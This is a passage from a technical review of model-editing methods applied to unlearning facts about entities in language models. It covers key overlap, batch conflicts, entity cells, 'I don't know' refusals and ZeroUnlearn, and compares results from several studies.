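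A partial shift may be too small to change the answer. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) analyse a simplified model in which the edited layer affects the prediction through a single attention layer. If the attention weights stay fixed, the edit's effect on the log-odds of the old and new answers is proportional to the overlap $s$. Suppose the old answer was nine times as probable as the new one before the edit, and the new answer is nine times as probable as the old one afterwards. On a prompt with an overlap of 0.5, the two answers would be equally probable, and with an overlap of 0.4, the old answer would still be about one and a half times as probable as the new one.

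Yan and colleagues conclude that an edit adds to the model's memory without replacing anything in it. The old association stays in the weights, and the new value counteracts it. If the overlap is too low, the new value's effect is too weak and the model still gives the old answer.

### Prompts with different words before the name

The key at "Chan" depends on all the text before it, so "Jackie Chan was born in" and "The city where the actor Jackie Chan was born is" give different keys, although the same city completes both. ROME accounts for some of this variation by setting $k_*$ to the mean of the keys over random prefixes. The overlaps of those keys with $k_*$ therefore average exactly 1, but the overlap for a single prefix can still be well above or below 1, and the average need not be 1 for text unlike the sampled prefixes.

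Yan and colleagues measured how much keys vary in Llama 2, using 100 facts from CounterFact. Their similarity measure was a normalised version of $k'^\top C^{-1}k_*$ that equals 1 for the original prompt. When they added 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text, the similarity ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9. Rephrasing the subject's name, such as changing "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia", generally brought it below 0.4. Shuffling the name's tokens had a similar effect, and some of the altered names produced keys that were no closer to the original key than a random key would be.

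Other facts about the entity are affected in the same way. Questions often place the relation before the name, as in "Which film school did Jackie Chan attend?", and the key at "Chan" can then carry some information about what is being asked. An edit computed from "Jackie Chan was born in" may therefore only partly apply to such a question. Because the key changes with the sentence, it is only an approximate address for the entity.

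### Prompts that never use the name

A model can also reveal facts about Jackie Chan when the prompt doesn't name him. If asked who starred with Chris Tucker in *Rush Hour*, the model has to recall the answer from tokens other than "Chan", such as the last token of the film's title. The layer uses the same edited weights for every token, but the edit's effect at the film's title depends on how much the film's key overlaps with Jackie Chan's.

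Dai and colleagues describe the keys of different subjects as nearly orthogonal, so the overlap between the actor's key and a film's key should usually be small. Editing a fact about the actor then leaves the association from film to actor almost unchanged. Adding more facts about him to the batch does not help if every prompt starts from his name, because all the keys then come from that name.

Near-orthogonality has exceptions, but they don't help in forgetting an entity. Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for keys close to those of CounterFact subjects, excluding passages that contained the subject itself. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage about career statistics that ended in "Kobe", from the name of another basketball player, Kobe Bryant. For the BMW Z3, it was a passage about a rally, which ended with the name of another car, the Toyota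 Celica. An edit to one athlete may therefore affect another athlete more than it affects a description of the first that doesn't name him.

### Prompts with the same words up to the name

When the relation comes after the name, the key cannot depend on the relation. "Jackie Chan was born in" and "Jackie Chan starred in" have the same key at "Chan", so their overlap is exactly 1. Editing the birthplace therefore adds the edit's full residual to the film prompt as well.

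The film fact survives because ROME finds the new value by gradient descent on a single relation, the birthplace. This pushes the residual to change whatever the later layers use to predict the birthplace, and any change to what they use to predict a film is accidental.

A simplified model shows how the same vector can change one answer and leave another alone. Suppose that the preference for the new birthplace depends on the state $h$ at "Chan" through the product $u_b^\top h$, and the preference for a new film through $u_f^\top h$. The vectors $u_b$ and $u_f$ stand for how the later layers extract each fact. The shortest residual that raises the first product by $g$ is

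$$r = \frac{g\,u_b}{\lVert u_b\rVert^2}, \qquad \text{which changes the second by} \qquad u_f^\top r = g\,\frac{u_f^\top u_b}{\lVert u_b\rVert^2}.$$

With $u_b = (1, 0)$, $u_f = (0.1, 1)$ and $g = 5$, the residual is $(5, 0)$. The birthplace product rises by 5 and the film product by only 0.5, although the edit adds the full residual for both prompts.

A hidden state has room for many such nearly independent directions. In GPT-2 XL it has 1,600 entries, and the cosine between two random directions in that space is typically around 1/40. The directions for real relations are not random, though. A question about Jackie Chan's nationality probably draws on some of the same information as a question about his birthplace, so editing one answer could well change the other.

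Some evidence suggests that models extract facts in roughly this linear way. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) trained a linear map from the hidden state for a landmark to the hidden state for its country. They used 50 training examples and only facts that the model already got right. For landmarks outside the training examples, the mapped state led the model to generate the right country 74 per cent of the time. This supports the simplified picture for basic relations, but is weaker evidence for facts such as the plot of a film.

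The term against essence drift also protects the other facts. It protects his profession directly and anything that shares directions with his profession indirectly. So even a key that matched every prompt about him would not be enough to make the model forget him.

### Several facts with one key

Editing more facts is the obvious remedy, but the layer can return only one output for all prompts that share a key. This limit applies even if an editor computes a residual for every known fact about Jackie Chan and gives the whole batch to MEMIT.

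Take two facts with the same key $k$ and separately computed residuals $r_1$ and $r_2$. Let $C$ now stand for the term $K_rK_r^\top$ in MEMIT's formula, including its weight $\lambda$, and let $a = k^\top C^{-1}k$. The batch has $RK^\top = (r_1 + r_2)k^\top$ and $KK^\top = 2kk^\top$. The Sherman-Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after a rank-one change, yields

$$(C + 2kk^\top)^{-1}k = \frac{C^{-1}k}{1 + 2a}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta k = (r_1 + r_2)\,\frac{a}{1 + 2a}.$$

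With $a = 1$, one residual alone produces half of the intended shift, and two equal residuals produce two thirds. Facts that require the same change therefore reinforce each other. If the residuals are opposite, they cancel and neither answer changes.

For $n$ facts, the shift is $a/(1 + na)$ times the sum of their residuals. The table shows what share of its own residual each fact receives when $a = 1$, first for equal residuals and then for mutually perpendicular ones.

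| Facts sharing the key | Equal residuals | Perpendicular residuals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The choice $a = 1$ is realistic. Averaged over the sampled keys, $a$ equals the number of entries in a key divided by $\lambda$. In GPT-J, where a key has 16,384 entries, the typical setting of $\lambda = 15{,}000$ gives an average of about 1.1. The key of a particular name may have a much larger $a$, which brings the shift closer to the plain average of the residuals. With ten perpendicular residuals, the shift would then contain about a tenth of each, hardly more than with $a = 1$.

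Spreading the change over several layers, as MEMIT does, can reduce the overall shortfall but not the disagreement. The prompts share the same state at "Chan" in every layer, before and after the edit, so no layer can map that state to a different target for each prompt. EMMET doesn't avoid the problem either, because it has no exact solution for such a batch.

The conflict comes from computing the residuals separately. The facts themselves may be compatible. In the simplified model, if $u_b$ and $u_f$ are perpendicular, $r_1$ changes only the birthplace and $r_2$ only the film, so their sum changes both. If the editor assigned $r_1 + r_2$ to both facts, each would receive two thirds of its intended change instead of one third. A method that coordinates the residuals can therefore do better with the same weight formula, and the consistency term in the joint update is meant to coordinate them.

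### Similar keys

In practice, prompts about one entity often have similar keys that are not identical. Dai and colleagues work out this case by writing the change at the key of fact $i$ as a weighted sum of all the residuals in the batch:

$$\Delta k_i = \sum_j \beta_{ij}\, r_j, \qquad \beta_{ij} = k_j^\top G^{-1} k_i.$$

Here $G$ is the matrix that the editor inverts. Their proof leaves out the preserved keys, but the algebra is the same with $G = K_rK_r^\top + KK^\top$. The weight $\beta_{ii}$ determines how much of its own residual fact $i$ receives. When another fact with key $k_j$ joins the batch, this weight changes to

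$$\beta_{ii}^{\text{new}} = \beta_{ii} - \frac{(k_i^\top G^{-1}k_j)^2}{1 + k_j^\top G^{-1}k_j}.$$

The subtracted term is a square divided by a positive number, so the weight cannot rise. The weight falls most when the new key is close to the old one, as it tends to be for a second fact about the same person. Two identical keys with $a = 1$ give $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{4}/\tfrac{3}{2} = \tfrac{1}{3}$, which agrees with the earlier result.

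Dai and colleagues plotted these weights for two subjects as they increased the number of facts edited together. The weight on each fact's own residual fell steadily but remained the largest, while the weights on the subject's other facts rose. Weights between different subjects stayed negligible. Identical keys would have made all the weights within a subject equal, so these keys must have differed somewhat.

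### What happens with several facts per subject

The most direct experiment on this conflict comes from the same paper. Dai and colleagues edited 10,000 facts from zsRE at once in each of Llama-2-7B, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They then took only the subjects with more than one fact in the batch, grouped them by number of facts, and measured how often the model generated the new answer. The success of the rival editors clearly declined as the number of facts per subject increased, as the calculation predicts.

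Their own editor, EAMET, remained stable. It uses the same formula for the weight change as MEMIT but chooses the residuals differently. While optimising each residual, it adds two penalties that push the similarities between residuals to match the similarities between their keys. The first penalises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two whole sets of similarities, and the second penalises the squared error for the closest keys. Facts with nearly the same key should therefore get nearly the same residual. EAMET can still make the model give different answers for those facts, which suggests that one vector can serve several relations, as in the simplified model.

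Success rates for the full batches of 10,000 facts fit this explanation on one model but fit it less neatly on another. Every fact in CounterFact has its own subject, while some facts in zsRE share a subject.

| Model | Editor | CounterFact ↑ | zsRE ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT | 90.1 | 54.1 |
| | EAMET | 90.5 | 91.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 25.0 | 76.6 |
| | EAMET | 89.1 | 89.5 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT performs about as well as EAMET until facts share subjects, and then does far worse. On Llama-2-7B, MEMIT does much worse on CounterFact, where no facts share a subject, than on zsRE. Part of this difference may come from the test, because Dai and colleagues put five extra tokens before the CounterFact prompts and none before the zsRE prompts. Still, shared subjects cannot be the only reason large batches fail.

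The experiment also tests a different task from unlearning. It assigns each fact its own new answer and checks whether the model gives those answers. Unlearning assigns every fact the same refusal, so the residuals might conflict less, and its success depends on how the model handles facts outside the batch.

Han and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the vectors that editors compute for unlearning. This method projects the vectors onto the few directions in which they vary most. The vectors from MEMIT and EMMET were widely scattered across prompts, which Han and colleagues take as a sign that the updates differ from prompt to prompt and may conflict. The vectors from their own method, which includes the consistency term, formed the tightest cluster.

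AlphaEdit is a problem for this interpretation because its vectors were also fairly compact, yet it produced the least forgetting of the four editors on RWKU. Agreement between the vectors is evidently not sufficient. AlphaEdit restricts its weight changes to unused directions, which may prevent the weights from producing even a consistent change. It is also unclear why its vectors are more compact than MEMIT's, since the two methods differ mainly in how they compute the weight change after finding the vectors. A projection of this kind shows that vectors are scattered, but it doesn't measure how much the scatter reduces forgetting.

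### Where the knowledge about an entity is stored

If a model stored everything about a person in one place, editing that place might avoid these conflicts. Three recent studies are relevant to whether such a place exists, though they looked for different things.

Han and colleagues ran causal tracing on people from RWKU and found the same two sites as the original work on GPT-2 XL: the middle layers at the last subject token and the last layers at the end of the prompt. Disabling the MLPs reduced the measured effect much more than disabling attention did. Their account of the second site is inconsistent. When describing their plots, they give attention the main role there, but in their discussion they say that the advantage of the MLPs is especially large at that site.

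Tracing tests one prediction at a time. It can show that two facts about Jackie Chan both pass through the middle MLPs at "Chan", but the model could be storing what it knows about him in one shared record or as many separate associations that happen to be in the same layers.

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single MLP neurons that each respond to one entity. They call these *entity cells*, after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical neuron that represents one person. In the notation used here, a neuron is one entry of the key together with the matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$. The MLP adds that column, scaled by the entry, to its output.

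To find an entity's cell, they ran the model on prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron at the last token of the name. They expressed each activation $z$ as a number of standard deviations from its mean on generic text, and ranked the neurons by

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A high score means that the neuron responds strongly to the entity, whatever the prompt asks about it. For 200 popular entities in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, 99 per cent of the top-ranked neurons were in layers 0 to 5 of the model's 28.

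Yona and colleagues then tested whether these neurons affect the recall of facts. They multiplied the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3, which reverses its contribution and makes it three times as strong. On a scale where 1.0 is the unmodified model's recall, recall of facts about Obama fell to 0.123, while recall of facts about Donald Trump hardly changed, at 0.996. Across all 200 entities, 131 neurons showed such an effect on their own entity without destabilising the model.

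They also ran the test in reverse. They replaced an entity's name in a question with the letter X, put an average entity's vector at that position and switched on the original entity's cell. The correct answer began with one of the model's five most likely next tokens for 63.3 per cent of the 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name. When they switched on another entity's cell instead, this happened for 1.8 per cent. These results may somewhat overstate the effect, because Yona and colleagues chose the strength of the intervention separately for each entity.

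Suppressing an entity cell can be written as a rank-one edit to the model's weights. Multiplying the neuron's activation by −3 at every token has the same effect as adding $-4\,w_j e_j^\top$ to $W_{\text{out}}$, where $w_j$ is the neuron's column in $W_{\text{out}}$ and $e_j$ is a vector with a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. Unlike ROME's update, this one is not computed from any one relation, so it could plausibly affect many facts at once. However, Yona and colleagues changed activations only temporarily, and their test across the 200 entities used two questions for each, which is far too few to show that a model has lost everything it knows about someone.

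In the other six models that Yona and colleagues examined, the candidate cells were also mostly in early layers, but the evidence that the cells affect recall was weaker. The entities were all well known, so it is still an open question whether a private person who appears in a handful of documents would have a cell.

Morand and colleagues treated the hidden state at the last token of a name as the entity's representation, then removed one attention or MLP block at a time to see how much it changed. Only the first layer had a causal effect. They conclude that there is "no clear location" where the model completes the representation, and that many layers build it up gradually and redundantly.

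Their main experiments concern names rather than facts. They trained a vector that prompts a model to write out an entity's full name from its hidden state alone. This worked for up to about 65 per cent of names, and best with states from the middle layers. It worked better for names that appear often in the training data. For rarer names, the last token often does not hold the whole name, and the model uses attention to retrieve the rest from the text. This could be a problem for editors that take their key from that token, particularly for the private individuals most likely to request erasure.

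The studies agree that models start to process an entity early, at its name, but they agree less about how concentrated that processing is. The tracing results point to middle layers, while the entity cells are in early layers. Both can be right if the early neurons identify the person and later layers add the facts, which is roughly how Yona and colleagues interpret their cells. It is harder to reconcile the finding that a single neuron can disrupt recall with the finding that removing a whole block beyond the first layer makes almost no difference.

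The two studies intervened differently, though. Morand and colleagues set a block's output to zero, and a redundant model can compensate for a missing contribution. Yona and colleagues reversed and amplified a neuron's output, which gives the later layers a misleading signal. Yona and colleagues also used different models and measured recall of facts instead of similarity between representations. An intervention at one point can therefore disrupt access to a person's facts even if no single point stores them, and the facts may still be in the weights afterwards.

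## What happens when existing editors are told to answer "I don't know"?

Edits compete when several facts about Jackie Chan share a key and each needs its own new answer. In unlearning, every question about him can get the same refusal, such as "I don't know", so this task might be easier for existing editors than ordinary editing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested five editors this way in *Editing as Unlearning*. Some matched or beat standard unlearning methods, and others destroyed the model.

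### The argument for a refusal

An editor needs a definite new answer, but unlearning only requires that the model stop giving the old one. Li and colleagues fill the gap with a refusal, which they write as $\varnothing$. For a forget set $S_F$, the edited model should satisfy

$$f_{\theta'}(x) = \begin{cases} \varnothing & \text{if } x \in S_F, \\ f_{\theta}(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

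The argument for editing a model to answer "I don't know" starts from the retraining standard, under which an unlearned model should behave like one that never saw the data. Developers train chat models to admit ignorance, so a chat model that never saw the data would say it doesn't know. Teaching the model to refuse would therefore reproduce the result of retraining, and an editor can do this by writing the refusal as the new answer. *KnowledgeSmith* likewise treats editing and unlearning as instances of one constrained optimisation problem.

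The weak step in this argument is the claim that a model refuses to answer when it doesn't know. Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, report a ROUGE score of 0.41 for TOFU's retain model on questions about the 20 authors it never saw. A plain "I don't know" would share almost no words with the reference answers, so this model was probably making answers up. It had been fine-tuned only on confident answers.

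### Five editors against four unlearning methods

Li and colleagues tested two kinds of knowledge in the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. For facts from the original training, they took TOFU's 217 questions about real authors and the wider world, made the models forget 40 of them and used the others to measure damage. For fine-tuned knowledge, they used PISTOL's 400 questions about invented sales and employment contracts and made the models forget 20.

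The comparison covered five editors (ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, GRACE and WISE) and four methods that train the model further. Gradient ascent uses only the forget set. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retained questions, and KL minimisation keeps the model's predictions on those questions close to the original ones. The method that Li and colleagues call DPO is closer to rejection tuning, because it trains the model on "I don't know" replies together with the retained questions. The last three methods could therefore learn from the retained questions, unlike the editors.

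The table gives ROUGE-1 recall, which ignores word order, unlike RWKU's ROUGE-L recall. In each cell, the first number is for forgotten questions (lower is better) and the second for retained ones (higher is better).

| Method | Llama-2, facts | Mistral, facts | Llama-2, contracts | Mistral, contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.82 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.16 / 0.69 | 0.27 / 0.76 |
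| Gradient difference | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.80 | 0.22 / 0.76 |
| KL minimisation | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.82 / 0.98 | 0.08 / 0.34 |
| DPO | 0.36 / 0.45 | 0.03 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.86 | 0.00 / 0.06 |
| ROME | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.02 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 / 0.01 | – | 0.00 / 0.00 | – |
| GRACE | 0.65 / 0.82 | 0.93 / 0.82 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.28 / 0.76 | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.68 / 0.94 | 0.05 / 0.36 |
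| AlphaEdit | 0.08 / 0.69 | 0.26 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.12 |

On Llama-2, AlphaEdit removed most of the 40 facts and kept most of the others. WISE removed fewer but also did less damage. ROME and MEMIT damaged the model so badly that it could no longer answer the retained questions either. GRACE hardly changed anything.

To compare methods by a single number, Li and colleagues subtract the forget score from 1 and add the retained score. The maximum is 2, and a model that forgets either nothing or everything scores about 1. Llama-2 scored only 0.82 on the factual questions before editing, so the practical maximum for them is about 1.8.

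Li and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit and WISE beat every unlearning method on knowledge from the original training, but the scores support this on Llama-2 and not on Mistral. On Llama-2, the summed scores were 1.61 for AlphaEdit, 1.48 for WISE and 1.32 for gradient difference. On Mistral, they were 1.52 for gradient difference, 1.40 for AlphaEdit and 1.08 for WISE, which lost most of the facts it was supposed to keep. Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model, was also hard to edit. AlphaEdit left a forget score of 0.52 on it, although its summed score of 1.33 was still the best of the four methods reported.

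The ranking also depends on how many questions the model has to forget. When Li and colleagues raised the number from 20 to 100 in steps of 20, gradient difference got forget scores of 0.17, 0.30, 0.07, 0.17 and 0.00 on Llama-2. The main comparison used 40 questions, where gradient difference did worst. At 100 questions, its combined score was about 1.78, above AlphaEdit's 1.64 at 80.

MEMIT's collapse after 40 edits is surprising, because it handled 10,000 on GPT-J. Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to excessive changes to the weights as edits accumulate. To save computation, they used only 1,000 samples to estimate the keys that edits should preserve, compared with 100,000 in the original work on AlphaEdit. The small sample may have hurt MEMIT, but AlphaEdit did not collapse with the same sample, and ROME failed with its default setting.

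Even a successful edit didn't always produce the intended refusal. When asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the model edited with AlphaEdit replied "204 years ago." The model edited with WISE did refuse. After gradient difference, the model answered with a sentence about Jane Austen's birth in Hampshire, which reveals her name.

### Why the contracts were harder

Editors did worse on fine-tuned knowledge. On Llama-2, AlphaEdit's score on the retained contracts fell to 0.25, while the contracts WISE should have removed still scored 0.68. Li and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models may store fine-tuned knowledge differently from knowledge from the original training, which these editors were designed to edit.

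Another possible reason is that the contract questions resemble one another. In another run on Llama-2, with 40 forgotten contract questions, AlphaEdit scored 0.00 on the forgotten contracts and 0.01 on the retained ones, but 0.73 on the questions about real authors and the world. The damage stayed mostly within the contracts, as we would expect if their keys overlap. AlphaEdit protects keys sampled from Wikipedia, where these invented contracts do not appear. Gradient difference, which trains on the retained contracts, scored 0.80 on them in the same run.

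Resemblance can't explain all of these losses. DPO also trains on the retained contracts, yet it lost nearly all of them in this run. On Mistral, AlphaEdit destroyed the real-world facts as well.

### A refusal written for each question

In the main experiments, Li and colleagues paired each question to be forgotten with a random sentence from a stock of "I don't know" replies. They found that this made the answers less trustworthy, so they had the model write a refusal for each question before editing. They prompted it to mention the question's subject and gave it three examples, including an apology for not knowing the capital of Singapore. They call this *self-improvement*.

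Twenty people then rated, from 1 to 5, how trustworthy each reply was and how well it fitted the question. The ratings counted only replies in which they judged that the model had forgotten the answer. In the 2026 version of their paper, Li and colleagues report that WISE's rating for fit rose by 0.39 to 3.21, while its rating for trustworthiness fell by 0.23 to 2.93, still the highest of the four methods compared. Both of AlphaEdit's ratings rose, but only to about 2.

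With 20 factual questions on Llama-2, the tailored refusals raised WISE's forget score on the original questions from 0.26 to 0.46, so the model revealed more of what it should have forgotten. AlphaEdit's score hardly changed, falling from 0.19 to 0.18. But the tailored refusals improved forgetting on rephrased questions for both editors.

A refusal that names the subject is also a problem when the goal is to forget a whole entity. One example in the prompt is "Sorry, I have no knowledge about the author name of Harry Potter", which makes sense from a model that has lost one fact about the books. A model that had forgotten *Harry Potter* altogether could infer only from the question that the name belongs to something with an author.

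### Merging questions

Li and colleagues' second adaptation reduces the number of edits by joining several questions into one prompt and pairing it with a single refusal. "I don't know" can answer both "Where was Jackie Chan born?" and "Who wrote *Hamlet*?", but no single new fact could, so joining them would make no sense in ordinary editing. Eighty questions in groups of five require 16 edits, so the weights accumulate fewer changes.

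The combined scores below are for 80 factual questions on Llama-2, calculated from the forget and retained scores that Li and colleagues report.

| Questions per prompt | Edits | ROME ↑ | MEMIT ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 1.005 | 0.997 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 20 | 1.400 | 1.632 |
| 5 | 16 | 1.622 | 1.646 |
| 8 | 10 | 1.539 | 1.481 |
| 10 | 8 | 1.179 | 1.240 |

With five questions per prompt, both editors went from useless to roughly level with AlphaEdit, which scored 1.636 without merging. Gradient difference scored 1.596. (Li and colleagues give MEMIT's score at five questions as 1.632, but their detailed results list that score under four questions.) With ten questions per prompt, the editors failed to remove most of the answers. Li and colleagues explain this as a trade-off in which merging more questions means fewer edits, and so less damage, but each edit has to cover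 a longer text.

Questions can be merged because they share the same refusal, but this doesn't explain why merging works so well. ROME and MEMIT normally take a key from one subject's name, and the questions in a merged prompt can have different subjects. Yet the edited model also stops answering the questions when they are asked separately. Perhaps the edits affect much more than their own keys. The score on retained facts did fall, from 0.82 before unlearning to about 0.7 after merging.

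Using the same refusal for every prompt also doesn't make the edits consistent inside the model. The editor still searches for a new vector for each prompt separately, and Han and colleagues found that the vectors MEMIT computes for unlearning are widely scattered. Merging avoids some of these conflicts by computing fewer vectors.

### Does the new answer have to be a refusal?

Hossain and Kagal compared three kinds of new answer, in a study that shares its title with Hossain's 2025 thesis at MIT. They edited all 400 questions about 20 of TOFU's invented authors in Llama-2-7B. For a question about the titles of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's books, the new answers were:

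- the single word "dummy", which earlier work had found more effective than "I don't know" with ROME;
- an *incorrect* answer, here a cookery book that the author never wrote;
- an *avoidant* answer, written by GPT-4, which disclaims any knowledge of her books and mentions *Pride and Prejudice* instead.

They tested ROME, WISE and IKE (In-Context Knowledge Editing). IKE leaves the weights unchanged and puts examples of the new answers into the prompt. In the table, the first number is TOFU's forget quality and the second is model utility. The usual threshold for forget quality is 0.05. The retain model scores 1 and 0.61.

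| New answer | ROME | IKE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dummy" | 0.12 / 0.15 | $5\times10^{-20}$ / 0.34 | $4\times10^{-21}$ / 0.61 |
| Incorrect | model broken | 0.25 / 0.47 | $9\times10^{-7}$ / 0.60 |
| Avoidant | model broken | $2\times10^{-17}$ / 0.45 | $2\times10^{-17}$ / 0.61 |

Two combinations pass the threshold, while none of the four unlearning methods compared does. Hossain and Kagal take this as evidence that editing can make a model forget better than standard unlearning can, but neither success is convincing on closer inspection.

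After ROME's edits, the model answers a question about a forgotten author by repeating the word "dummy". Its ROUGE score on the authors it should remember is 0.09, compared with 0.98 for the retain model. Readers could easily tell the edited model from one that was never trained on the forgotten authors, but it passes the forget quality test because the test uses the probabilities of prepared true and false answers, not the text the model generates.

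IKE passes with incorrect answers, but these come from the same set of false answers that TOFU uses to compute the truth ratio. Making one of them more probable directly raises the ratio, whether or not the model has lost any knowledge. Because IKE works by adding examples to the prompt, anyone with access to the weights can still get the original answers by leaving those examples out.

Hossain and Kagal's WISE results are not a fair test of the method. Their setup did not apply the stored edits when the model generated text, so the model kept giving the true answers, with ROUGE scores above 0.96 on the authors it was supposed to forget. Li and colleagues got real refusals from WISE.

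ROME's results fit the idea behind query merging. After 400 edits, the model still partly worked only when all the edits had the same target. It produced gibberish when the targets were incorrect or avoidant answers, which differ from question to question. But those answers are also much longer than the one-word shared target, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a shared target from that of a short one.

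### ZeroUnlearn: removing the old output

The editors above push the layer's output towards a new answer, but part of the old output can remain. ZeroUnlearn, the method of Lin and colleagues, tries to remove it. Let $K_f$ hold the keys of the facts to forget, $M_f = WK_f$ the layer's current outputs for them, and $M_n$ the outputs for a neutral answer. As before, $K_0$ and $M_0$ are keys and outputs to preserve. The new matrix $\tilde W$ should make three quantities small:

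$$\lVert M_f^\top \tilde W K_f\rVert^2 + \lVert \tilde W K_f - M_n\rVert^2 + \lVert \tilde W K_0 - M_0\rVert^2.$$

The last two terms are MEMIT's. The first is new, and it is zero when every new output is perpendicular to every old one.

Lin and colleagues make it exactly zero by multiplying $W$ by a matrix $D$ instead of adding a change, so that $\tilde W = DW$. They compute a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span the old outputs, using a singular value decomposition of $M_f^\top$, and put them in the columns of $V$. The projection $P = I - VV^\top$ removes everything that lies along those vectors. If $D$ begins with $P$, no output of the layer can contain any part of the old ones. With a penalty on the size of the change, the remaining least-squares problem has the solution

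$$D = P(A + W)W^\top\left(W(B + I)W^\top\right)^{-1},$$

$$A = M_nK_f^\top + M_0K_0^\top, \qquad B = K_fK_f^\top + K_0K_0^\top.$$

The earlier two-dimensional example shows what the projection does. The layer returned $(1, 1)$ for the key $k_* = (1, 1)$, so

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the neutral output is $(0, 2)$, the closest output that $P$ allows is $(-1, 1)$, which is perpendicular to the old output. But $P$ also applies to every other key, so if the layer should keep returning $(1, 0)$ for one of them, the closest output it can now return is $(0.5, -0.5)$.

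Each independent output that ZeroUnlearn removes therefore takes one direction away from the layer for all inputs, so the method suits only a few facts. In Llama-3.2-3B, a layer's output has 3,072 entries, so removing 50 facts takes away less than 2 per cent of the directions, while removing 1,000 can take away almost a third. AlphaEdit, by contrast, restricts which keys an edit responds to and doesn't require the old output to disappear.

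When Lin and colleagues raised the number of forgotten CounterFact facts in Llama-3.2-3B from 10 to 1,000, the score on neighbouring questions fell from 20.6 to 12.2 per cent. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well, rose from 13.1 to 14.3. Forgetting was best at 50 facts, where the old answers had an average probability of 0.4 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent at 1,000 facts.

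Their main tests remove 50 randomly chosen facts at a time and average over ten repetitions. These are the results for Qwen-3-4B, in percentages.

| Method | CounterFact, old answer ↓ | CounterFact, neighbours ↑ | zsRE, old answer ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 12.8 | 30.6 |
| ROME | 14.2 | 13.1 | 30.7 |
| MEMIT | 0.8 | 12.8 | 29.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.6 | 12.5 | 28.5 |
| ZeroUnlearn | 0.0 | 9.4 | 25.4 |

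ZeroUnlearn causes the most forgetting of these methods, but on CounterFact it beats AlphaEdit by only 0.6 points and loses 3 points more on neighbouring questions. On zsRE, the model keeps most of its old score whichever editor is used. ROME has almost no effect here, even with 1,000 facts on Llama-3.2-3B, which is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' finding that using it on 40 facts destroyed Llama-2. Some of the differences between editors in these studies may therefore come from how the researchers ran the editors.

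For larger sets, Lin and colleagues use a variant that, like AlphaEdit, adds a change to the weights and confines it to unused key directions. It penalises new outputs that are not perpendicular to the old ones, rather than strictly requiring them to be. Solving the problem exactly would take an impractically large matrix, so they use gradient descent. With 1,000 CounterFact facts on Llama-3.2-3B, the variant reduced the score for the old answers from 22.1 to 0.0 per cent, while AlphaEdit reduced it to 1.4. The neighbour score fell from 20.6 to 12.4 with the variant and to 15.7 with AlphaEdit.

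In ZeroUnlearn, at least, the choice of neutral answer has little effect on forgetting. The method uses the end-of-text marker by default, but Lin and colleagues also tried "I don't know." and "Hello." with 50 facts on Llama-3.2-3B. On CounterFact, the old answers kept an average probability of 0.4 per cent with the end-of-text marker, 1.0 per cent with the refusal and 0.2 per cent with the greeting. When they dropped the neutral answer on Qwen-3-4B and relied on the projection alone, the zsRE score was 25.6 instead of 25.4. A refusal may still give users a more helpful reply.

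### Facts outside the list

The main tests in all three studies use the edited facts, sometimes reworded. Li and colleagues question the model about the facts they edited. Hossain and Kagal edit every question that TOFU has about their 20 authors, so no other facts about those authors are left to test. Most facts in CounterFact have a subject that no other fact shares, so there is rarely a second fact about the same entity to test.

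In principle, ZeroUnlearn could affect unlisted facts. Prompts that are identical up to and including "Jackie Chan" produce the same output at "Chan" in the edited layer, so removing that output changes all of them. But the other layers still contribute to the hidden state and may supply the same information.

Lin and colleagues tested ZeroUnlearn on RWKU, whose questions concern real people, and it had little effect. The score for the original answers fell from 39.7 to 35.7 per cent at the first of three difficulty levels and from 39.1 to 34.0 per cent at the third. AlphaEdit lowered the score to 37.2 and 37.5 per cent at the same levels. Gradient ascent lowered it to below 3 per cent, but the model's perplexity was then around 1,000, so it could no longer write coherent text.

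A direct test of entity-level unlearning would be to edit ten facts about an entity, such as Jackie Chan, and then ask the model about an eleventh. The result would probably depend on which ten facts were edited and how similar their prompts were to the new question.

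## Which prompts should the update be built from?

A forget set is only a sample of what a model knows about an entity, so whoever runs the unlearning has to choose prompts that will make the model forget the rest too. Researchers have drawn these samples from Wikidata, Wikipedia and the model itself.

### How a poor sample limits forgetting

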